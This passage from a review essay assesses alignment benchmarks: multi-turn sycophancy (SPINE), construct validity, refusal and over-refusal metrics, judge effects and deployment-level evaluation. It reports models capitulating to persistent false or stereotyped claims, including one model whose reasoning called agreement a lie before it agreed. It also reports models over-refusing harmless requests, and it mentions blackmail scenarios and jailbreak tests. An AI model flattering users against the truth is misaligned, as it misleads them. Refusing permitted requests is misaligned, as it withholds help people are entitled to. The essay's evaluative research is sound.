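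Truncated conversations and judging errors could both exaggerate the decline. When a conversation grew too long for a model to process, the researchers dropped its oldest part, which could include the instruction itself. They rule this out for their mixed condition, where every active instruction was at most 15 turns old and accuracy still fell by 27%. In a check on replies written to comply with an instruction, the judge reported a violation in 11.5% of cases, though some of those replies may not have complied as intended. If such errors were independent, a reply that followed three instructions perfectly would pass all three checks only about 70% of the time. That could account for part of the drop when instructions accumulate. It would not explain the decline with a single instruction, because the judge assesses each turn separately and there is no obvious reason its assessments would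 become stricter towards the end.

SEQUOR measures the share of replies that comply at each turn, including replies from models that have already failed at an earlier turn. This share is not quite the same as $q_t$, but a steady fall in it still means that first-turn accuracy overstates how well a model follows instructions later.

### Giving way to a persistent user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A single-turn test can check whether a model agrees when the user states a wrong opinion, but a user may keep arguing after a correct reply. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 500 five-turn conversations that records how soon a model abandons its position. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 25 turns.

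In SPINE, a language model plays a user who is confidently wrong and never concedes. It reads each reply, chooses a tactic from a list of 24, such as an emotional appeal or a claim that everybody knows this, and writes a one-sentence challenge. The conversation stops when the tested model states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, which the researchers call collapse. Half of the 200 opening questions contain a factual error and half contain a stereotype. These are the percentages of stereotype conversations in which four commercial models had collapsed:

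| Model | Turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 30 | 46 | 49 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 41 | 54 | 57 | 62 |

All four models would have received a perfect score on a single-turn test. On the factual questions, between 2% and 8% of first replies failed to state the correct position, but by turn 25 between 65% and 97% of conversations had failed.

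These totals can only go up, so their rise does not show that the risk grows from turn to turn. The per-turn rates differ from those in the invented example. Gemini's average rate is about 12% per turn between turns 2 and 5, 5% between turns 6 and 10, and a little over 1% after that. DeepSeek's pattern is similar. One likely reason is that the model abandons its weakest positions early, so the remaining conversations are those where it is hardest to move. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of models under adversarial questioning, also found that the risk of failure changes over a conversation, so researchers should measure how it changes rather than assume that it rises.

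The four models rank in the same order at turn 5 as at turn 25, for both stereotypes and factual errors. A comparison may therefore need several turns but not 25, at least for models as far apart as these. The gaps between models are less stable than their order, and GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 on stereotypes shrinks from nine points to one.

SPINE also includes two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that received different training after the base model. Neither the Instruct version nor the Think version, which reasons before it answers, failed on the first turn of a stereotype conversation. By turn 25, Instruct had collapsed in 44% of conversations and Think in 62%. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors even without pairing the questions, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. On factual errors, the two versions were almost level, at 90% and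 88%. This is the closest SPINE comes to comparing training methods, and a single-turn test of stereotypes would have found no difference. But it covers only one model from each training recipe, and both had access to only the ten most recent turns.

Judge errors matter more here because the judge can wrongly end a conversation at any of up to 25 turns. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, a model that never collapsed would still appear to do so in 22% of conversations. False alarms probably explain only a small part of GPT-5.6 Terra's 20%, although a 1% rate would be enough to produce all of it. A human annotator checked 50 turns from the stereotype conversations, half of which the judge had marked as collapses, and agreed with 90% of the verdicts. The annotator must therefore have confirmed at least 20 of the 25 collapses. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the models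 under test.

What the user says seems to matter more than the number of turns. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 on factual errors fell from 50% to 20%. Models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals but only 22% of plain objections. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise found that three small open models gave in more often over several rounds than in one, but that objections without an argument had little effect on two of them.

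Adding turns does not always make a test harder. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images and looked for sycophancy in their reasoning. On every dataset but one, pressure over several turns produced less sycophancy than pressure in a single message. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds of giving way were about 41 times as high with a single message. A single message with a strongly stated opinion can therefore be a severe test of some models.

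### Capability or alignment

A defender of single-turn tests can object that many of these failures have little to do with alignment. Keeping track of five facts over ten messages is a skill, and a model that lacks it is weak rather than misaligned. The fix would then be a better base model, and researchers comparing DPO with PPO could reasonably leave the problem to others.

Some of these failures probably come more from limited skill than from a bad disposition, since extra reasoning removes them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, self-conditioning did not depend on model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helps less with early wrong guesses. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance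 as the other models.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the necessary ability but misread what the user wants. On four of the sharded tasks, GPT-5.2 solved about 91% of problems when it received the full request in one message (the paper gives the average as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%) and 48.5% when the request was spread over several turns. It solved 72.6% when a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request. A memory tool that stored facts from the conversation raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause.

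If alignment means following a user's intentions, then misreading them is an alignment failure even without a bad motive. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out information the model needs. Their experiment doesn't establish this. The second model recovered more than half of the loss from the same conversation, which means that much of the missing information must have been in the conversation or in the rewriting rules the researchers had derived from a few sample tasks. Liu and colleagues also point out that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, whereas a real person might.

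Sycophancy is the hardest case to explain as a lack of ability. For the models whose reasoning was visible, Tang and colleagues had another language model check whether the correct position still appeared in the reasoning when the model gave in. It did in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held out until turn 12. In its reasoning at that turn, it described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it then agreed and left the correction out. Visible reasoning is not a complete record of how a model arrives at a reply, but these cases are hard to explain by ignorance.

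The objection is also much less convincing when all the methods start from the same baseline, because any weakness in the baseline then affects every method. If one trained copy still follows an instruction at turn 20 and another no longer does, and this difference recurs across training runs, then the difference in training caused it. The training may have changed what the model can do or what it tends to do, but in either case a user would have reason to prefer the first copy.

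## The case that the scores measure the wrong thing

Some critics think the length of a test is secondary, because adding turns to a test of a badly defined quality does not make it a good test. Critics who ask for longer conversations assume that the tests already measure the right qualities. But a researcher who measures harmlessness by counting refusals could extend the test from one turn to 25 and learn how long a model keeps refusing, without learning whether it refuses the right requests. For these critics, whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all matters more than the fact that 68% of published ones are single-turn.

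### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities like personality that nobody can observe directly. Harmlessness has no reference point for checking a score, unlike temperature, where anyone can check a thermometer in boiling water.

Researchers check tests against other tests. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity if they agree less with measures of other qualities. For example, two tests of sycophancy should rank models in a similar order, and neither should rank them in the same order as a mathematics test. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske combined the two checks by measuring each of several qualities with several methods. Their design can also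 reveal when two tests agree only because they share a method, such as multiple-choice questions.

Most of the audits below use Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on two tests and $n$ is the number of models, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

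Benchmark makers often skip these checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give harmlessness as an example.

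Only about 36 of the benchmarks (8.1%) tested alignment, so the percentages mainly describe tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 16% figure is low enough that reviewers' errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. However, a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its makers never checked, so the more useful evidence comes from researchers who tested the scores themselves.

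### Scores that follow general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety tests measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense, and put them in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After standardising the columns, they calculated the first principal component, $PC_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along this component:

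$$C_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test.

The correlation with general capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so MT-Bench was at least as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability test. Some of the best base models, which have had no chat training, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present gains in capability as gains in safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

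The models in this study ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and almost every score rises with size over such a range. A comparison of alignment methods, however, starts every method from the same model, so most differences in capability cancel out. The correlations are therefore a good reason not to treat a company's high MT-Bench score as evidence of alignment, but they do not show that DPO's one-point gain over a supervised baseline was a gain in capability. They also do not show what else the gain might consist of.

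Later work has found a less uniform pattern. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured the capability of 21 models from 2024 and 2025 with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more capable models tended to do worse. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, was 0.08. When the researchers added about 20 more models, the two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain both changes. The link between safety and capability seems to depend on the kind of safety and on which models researchers include.

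### Tests of one quality that disagree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out both validity checks in a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the quality they were supposed to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, then analysed the other 48, all of which were single-turn.

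Capability tests meant to measure the same quality generally correlated with each other. However, tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning, so they failed the discriminant check. Safety tests did worse on the convergent check, as correlations between two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, were often close to zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, which supports part of the earlier finding by Ren and colleagues.

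BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Among the models tested, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

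The format of a test also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly two tests would correlate, based on whether they measured the same quality and whether they used the same scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a quality (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests scored by a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a quality no longer predicted stronger agreement.

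AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use judge models, so if an alignment method does well on all three, part of the agreement may come from the shared way of scoring. The study did not include these three tests, so this is an inference from other judged tests.

Sometimes format alone decides the result. On bAbI, a reasoning test, the instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers test formatting skills separately, so that formatting errors don't count as failures in the quality being tested.

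Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between safety tests as proof that the tests are badly made. They assigned the group labels themselves, and two tests labelled "refusal" may deliberately cover different kinds of request. Still, when a paper finds a method safer on one refusal test, readers have little reason to expect the same result on another.

### Why refusal rate is a poor measure of safety

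Training that only makes a model more cautious can count as progress on a refusal test, even if the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that did better on refusal tests to do worse on over-refusal tests, which measure how often a model declines harmless requests that look dangerous.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful. Model A refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 2%. A answers one harmful request and refuses 19,980 harmless ones, while B answers five and refuses 1,998. A has the better refusal rate on harmful requests, but that rate doesn't count the harmless requests it refuses or measure how much damage each harmful answer could do. A may be the better model if each harmful answer could help someone build a weapon, but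 most people would choose B if the harmful requests are for insults.

Researchers can avoid this problem by including harmless requests, as Janiak and colleagues did, but a badly chosen formula can bring it back. R-Judge shows a model 571 records of AI agents at work, 52.7% of them unsafe, and asks which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

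$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}\approx0.690$$

Wang and colleagues found that 5 of 21 models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, lower than a program that always answers "unsafe", although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. The records themselves may be fine, and a simple remedy is to use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. It would give that program a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

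Counting completed harm instead of refusals causes a different problem, because a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. AgentHarm, for example, gives a model tools and harmful tasks and scores it on how much of each task it completes. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. The score alone cannot show whether it declined the tasks or was unable to do them. Lack of skill doesn't guarantee a good score, though, because Mistral-Nemo, another small model, scored only 0.35.

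### Is refusal one quality?

All these measures assume that refusing harmful requests is a single tendency that is stronger in some models than in others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this assumption with public HarmBench results for 81 models on 398 requests. Of these, 199 were direct requests for something harmful, 99 were set in a longer scenario and 100 were for copyrighted text. Two judge models had scored every reply, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

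Their analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the model's strength on dimension $k$, $b_{jk}$ is the item's difficulty, $a_{jk}$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. If refusal were a single quality, one dimension ($d=1$) should be enough to predict the results. For each of five splits of the data, the researchers hid a fifth of the results, estimated the other quantities from the rest, and checked how well different versions of the formula predicted the hidden part.

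The version with separate dimensions for direct, scenario and copyright requests predicted best among the simpler versions. Its log-loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one-dimensional version. It typically gave the actual result a probability of about 77%, while the one-dimensional version gave it about 72%. It predicted better in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues conclude that one HarmBench score does not measure a single tendency to refuse.

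Copyright requests account for much of the separation. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. The estimated correlation between direct and scenario requests was 0.785, but copyright requests correlated with the other two groups at only 0.45 and 0.60.

The evidence that the remaining requests also measure more than one quality is weaker. Without the copyright items, adding a second dimension reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Some of that gain may come from a poor fit of the one-dimensional model, because the same type of model had done unusually badly on the full set, worse even than a simpler one that treats all items as equally informative.

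Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse. The two companies' models still differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched the models separately for each group of requests, only one difference remained. This fits the idea that the overall score mixes several qualities, but the matching used the same items, so it could have hidden real differences between the companies.

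For alignment methods, the copyright problem is probably smaller than the audit suggests. Copies of one base model have memorised much the same texts, so memorisation should explain little of the difference between DPO and KTO. A single HarmBench score can still hide the fact that a method reliably refuses direct requests but fails when someone puts the same request in a story. Reporting the three groups separately would reveal this without extra testing.

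### When every method loses to the baseline

The re-test in *LSC-DPO* raises the question of how much a verdict depends on the judge. The original Arena-Hard judge, a GPT-4 model from November 2023, is no longer available, so *LSC-DPO* used GPT-4.1 to score the SimPO team's Llama-3-8B models on both the original prompts (version 0.1) and the hard prompts from version 2.0.

The table below shows the results next to the AlpacaEval 2 scores from the same paper, all as percentages. Contrastive preference optimisation is a different method from Yang and colleagues', though both are abbreviated CPO. R-DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF are other preference optimisation methods.

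| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v0.1 (95% interval) | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 6.8 | 26.4 (24.5–28.1) | 9.2 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 11.2 | 22.4 (21.1–24.0) | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 19.7 | 20.1 (18.4–22.2) | 1.8 |
| DPO | 19.2 | 16.3 (14.9–17.9) | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 19.5 | 14.5 (13.2–15.8) | 1.4 |
| IPO | 8.6 | 13.4 (12.1–14.9) | 1.4 |
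| ORPO | 6.4 | 12.4 (11.2–13.6) | 1.1 |
| KTO | 16.9 | 10.3 (9.2–11.4) | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.1 | 7.7 (6.8–8.5) | 0.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, every method except ORPO beats the baseline, and SimPO scores almost three times as high as the baseline. On both versions of Arena-Hard, the baseline beats every method. Sampling error can't explain the version 0.1 results, since even the best method's interval lies entirely below the baseline's. If the Arena-Hard figures are correct, preference optimisation made this model worse at answering difficult requests, or at least lowered the scores the judge gave its answers.

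The new judge may have caused this result, but this cannot be determined from the figures. GPT-4.1 produced the scores in both Arena-Hard columns, so the differences between them come from the prompts and the reference model. Isolating the judge's effect would require scoring the same replies with both the old judge and the new one, which is no longer possible. There is also evidence that the judge was not the only cause. Pang and colleagues used the same judge and prompts, but their score for the baseline was more than 22 points lower, which suggests that the two groups ran the baseline differently or that one of them made a mistake.

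Other studies suggest that the judge's influence depends on what it has to decide. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge in two of their tests, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 for blackmail and leaks and 0.98 for jailbreaks. For refusals on AgentHarm, agreement with a second judge was only 0.69. Deciding which of two helpful replies is better is probably harder still, because the judge has no specific forbidden act to look for. This would fit the wide gap between the two published AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

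### Leaked and saturated tests

Contamination occurs when test items leak into a model's training data, so its score partly measures memory. Reusing old material, as AlpacaEval 2 does, raises the risk. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some items from earlier ones. When alignment methods are compared on copies of the same starting model, however, items leaked into that model's training data affect every copy. Leaks distort the comparison mainly when the methods learn from different preference data and only some of those data contain the test items.

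A benchmark is saturated when the models' scores are so close together that the remaining differences mean little. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study that rated saturation as high or very high in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues were left with only HarmBench to analyse in their audit because models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three other sets of harmful requests. A set that leading models have saturated may still separate the smaller models used in most alignment papers, though Li, Yin and colleagues' results with Mistral show that it doesn't always.

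### Can a flawed score still rank methods?

A defender can accept most of this criticism but argue that a flawed score may still rank methods correctly. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier. Stewart and colleagues themselves agree that a mixed score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough.

The reply works if the scores are off by about the same amount for every method. But preference optimisation changes the length, tone and caution of responses, and these features affect both judge models' scores and refusal counts. Uneven errors can change the ranking, as they did for the two Mistral models that fell down the AlpacaEval leaderboard after the length correction.

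One way to test the reply is to check whether different scores rank models the same way. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The rankings differed greatly. Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on AgentHarm, correctly labelled only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge as safe, the lowest share of any model. The tests measure different behaviours, so this doesn't make any of them invalid, but a developer who chooses a model by one "safety" score could choose a different model with another.

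Two tests of similar behaviour agreed much better. AgentHarm safety correlated with resistance to jailbreaks at 0.72 after adjustment for capability. The 95% interval, which allows for similarities between models from the same developer, is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so convergent validity requires this kind of agreement.

The scores in *LSC-DPO* allow a more direct test of the reply because they compare alignment methods rather than companies' models. Excluding the baseline, the eight methods in the table rank in nearly the same order on both versions of Arena-Hard, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though the prompts and the reference model changed and most scores fell to a small fraction of their earlier level. Changing the starting model affects the order more. On AlpacaEval 2, the order of the same eight methods on Qwen3-8B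 has a correlation of 0.83 with their order on Llama-3-8B.

The correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 is only 0.50, and it falls to 0.15 if the baseline is included as a ninth entry. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the models tested. *LSC-DPO* may have trained its own versions for AlpacaEval 2, while the Arena-Hard scores are for the models the SimPO team released.

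Correlations from so few cases are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues initially tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the share of safe records cleared on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.50 across eight methods is therefore compatible with no relationship.

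The reply is strong when the test and judge stay much the same, but weak when a different test of general helpfulness replaces the first. If SimPO ranks above KTO on AlpacaEval 2, that is good evidence that the order will be similar on new prompts of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that SimPO is the better way to make a model helpful.

Even on a single test, how methods rank depends on how well researchers tune each one. *LSC-DPO* trained DPO with five values of $\beta$. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 19.2% at the lowest value to 6.6% at the highest, slightly below the baseline. That range covers almost the whole gap between the best and worst of the eight methods, so a careless choice of $\beta$ could move DPO from near the top of the table to near the bottom.

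## The case that only a deployed system can be judged aligned

Even a perfect test of harmlessness would measure only the model, and few people use a model by itself. A company that builds a medical assistant writes a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's messages, and may add a memory, a document search, tools and its own interface. Together these make up the scaffold. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that tests of a model, however good, cannot show whether a product built on it is aligned.

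### Four levels of evidence

Proponents of this view want researchers to tie each claim about alignment to the level of its evidence. Model-level evidence concerns what training did to the model, for example that a developer used DPO. Response-level evidence comes from scoring outputs on fixed inputs, as AlpacaEval 2 and AdvBench do. Interaction-level evidence concerns how a model takes part in a conversation, including whether it asks about unclear requests and helps clear up misunderstandings. Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system in use, including its users, rules and human oversight.

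The argument behind these levels rests on a formula for deployed behaviour:

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

$M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffold, and $C$ is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what tasks and under whose supervision. A test of the model alone gives information about $M$ but not about $S$ or $C$, so it cannot determine $B$. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, because no amount of the same kind of data would determine its value.

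For example, suppose two medical services use the same model, and a user asks each about a drug interaction. The first service passes the question straight to the model and returns the first reply. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone would give both services the same score.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how large such differences are. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks GPT-4o whether a potassium supplement is safe. When told to ask questions first, the model asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests, then advises against potassium until the user has had a test. Without that instruction, it immediately warns that the combination can raise potassium too much and tells the user not to start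 without the doctor's confirmation. Asking questions first improved the advice, but the reply without them already contained the most important warning.

Applied strictly, the argument also counts against tests of deployed systems. A system tested in one hospital may behave differently in another, or in the same hospital after the company rewrites the system prompt. Evidence from any level needs some extrapolation, and the less behaviour changes with $S$ and $C$, the further it can safely be extrapolated.

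### An audit of 16 benchmarks

Vishwarupe and colleagues recruited two outside coders to read the papers and documentation for 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard. The coders scored each benchmark on eight dimensions, with 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for explicitly measured. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores (0.87 after correction for chance). Counting the final scores gives this picture:

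| Dimension | What a full score requires | Full | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The test rewards resolving unclear requests | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| User control | The test checks whether users can inspect or redirect the process | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Verification support | The test checks whether a reply helps the user to verify it | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Memory | The model must keep track of earlier turns | 4 | 3 | 9 |
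| Common ground | The test scores how a model builds shared understanding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Repair | The test measures who does the work of fixing misunderstandings | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Personalisation | The model must adapt to a particular user | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Workflow | Rules, review or authority affect what counts as success | 1 | 10 | 5 |

None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or citing evidence. Many use judge models and checklists, but these help the tester rather than the user. Fifteen also don't measure whether the user can control how the model reaches its answer. The exception, τ-bench, tests agents that use tools under a company's rules, and it received only partial credit.

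A benchmark can contain several turns and still miss most of this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of MT-Bench's fixed follow-up questions. The first question asks for a blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, and the second tells the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A model that began by asking what the user did in Hawaii would get the same second message and have nothing to rewrite. The coders gave MT-Bench full marks for testing memory, but a model can lose points on it for sensibly asking for clarification.

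*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks from real conversations of up to five turns. The model under test receives the earlier turns as a finished transcript, including another chatbot's replies, and writes only the last reply. A judge scores that reply against a checklist of 5 to 10 questions. The user's messages are realistic, but the test cannot show whether the model would have asked a useful question or caused problems earlier in the conversation.

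The coders applied some rules more strictly than others. Under the written rules, a benchmark earns partial credit for verification support if it includes explanations or similar output, even if nobody tests whether they help the user. One coder gave HELM this credit, but the final score was 0. Arena-Hard received partial credit for workflow because its prompts came from real users, although the rule requires a task workflow or the use of tools. The paper describes settling doubtful cases at the lower score as conservative, but low scores also support its thesis. A more generous reading would turn some of the zeros for verification into ones but probably wouldn't produce any twos, so the finding that none of these benchmarks measures verification support would still hold.

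### One scaffold, three reactions

The audit shows what benchmarks leave out but not whether those omissions matter. To test this, Vishwarupe and colleagues kept three models fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, 12 of which lacked facts needed for the answer. Each model answered every question under four system prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. The first prompt was plain. The second told the model to clear up missing facts first, the third to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the fourth to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

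The two coders scored the transcripts for clarification, user control and verification support without being told which prompt the model had received. These are the average scores for verification support on the incomplete questions, out of 2:

| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan first | Help to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
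| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum and left GPT-4o's unchanged, while Llama scored lower with it. The top-ranked model therefore changed from Llama under the plain prompt to Claude under the verification prompt. Each score comes from only 12 transcripts, but Llama's lead under the plain prompt is at least 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

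The experiment is weaker evidence about alignment than it appears from these numbers. The verification prompt included instructions to do exactly what the coders were scoring, so Claude's perfect score mainly shows that it followed an instruction. The coders could also tell which prompt had produced a reply when it listed its confidence and assumptions, so they can't have been fully blind. They discussed their disagreements and then scored the same transcripts again, which probably raised the reported agreement.

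GPT-4o's result is odd because the model follows the verification prompt and scores a 2 in the paper's sample conversation about lisinopril, yet the prompt made no difference to its average score in the experiment. Either the sample is unusual or something went wrong in the runs. Repeating the experiment with GPT-4o would be inexpensive.

The paper also concludes that Claude offers help with checking whether or not the user needs it, since it scored 0.75 on the complete questions and 0.79 on the incomplete ones. But these averages include the replies to the verification prompt, which account for 0.50 of the 0.79, so they are weak evidence of what Claude does when nobody asks for such help.

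### Four objections

The first objection that Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that only model-level tests can scale. They reply that comparable scores are of limited use if they are not valid, and propose that laboratories run every model in the same few scaffolds. Their experiment suggests that this is practical, because it needed only a fixed list of questions and four system prompts. At the prices quoted earlier, running AlpacaEval 2 under four system prompts would cost about $40 instead of $10. But products use many different scaffolds, and if models react to scaffolds as differently as these three did, a company could not assume that the results hold for its own product.

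Companies also measure their deployed products, through usage data and experiments on live users. The paper's reply is that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not whether users can check what it tells them. This is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence about what companies measure, and some may well track errors and complaints. A better reason for public tests is that outsiders can't inspect a company's internal data. The paper comes close to this argument when it accepts that the field should standardise what companies do.

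The paper's answer to the complaint about sample size is its least convincing. The main audit covered 11 benchmarks, and the researchers added HELM, RewardBench, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and SafetyBench to show that the pattern holds. Most of these test knowledge, reasoning or reward models, so nobody would expect them to score how well a reply helps a user. Benchmarks that test citations or stated confidence would have been a harder check. The audit supports the claim that widely used benchmarks don't measure verification, but not that all benchmarks fail to do so.

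The last objection is that the zeros result from how the rubric was designed. Three of its eight dimensions (common ground, repair and workflow) rest on earlier work by the same research group, and any list of qualities that benchmark makers never meant to test will produce many zeros. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the rubric is not neutral and say that another one would complement theirs. That is fair, but the number of zeros from a rubric that isn't neutral proves little, so each dimension has to be justified separately. The case for verification support is strong in medicine or law, where a user may act on a wrong answer, but weak when a user asks for a poem.

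### Products or methods

The argument clearly counts against moving from a benchmark score to a claim about a product. It does less damage to comparisons of alignment methods. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are copies of one model trained with two methods, and $f$ now stands for a score, the difference between them is

$$\Delta(S,C)=f(M_A,S,C)-f(M_B,S,C)$$

A scaffold that shifts both scores equally doesn't change which method ranks higher. The ranking changes only if the scaffold affects the two scores differently enough to outweigh the original gap between them.

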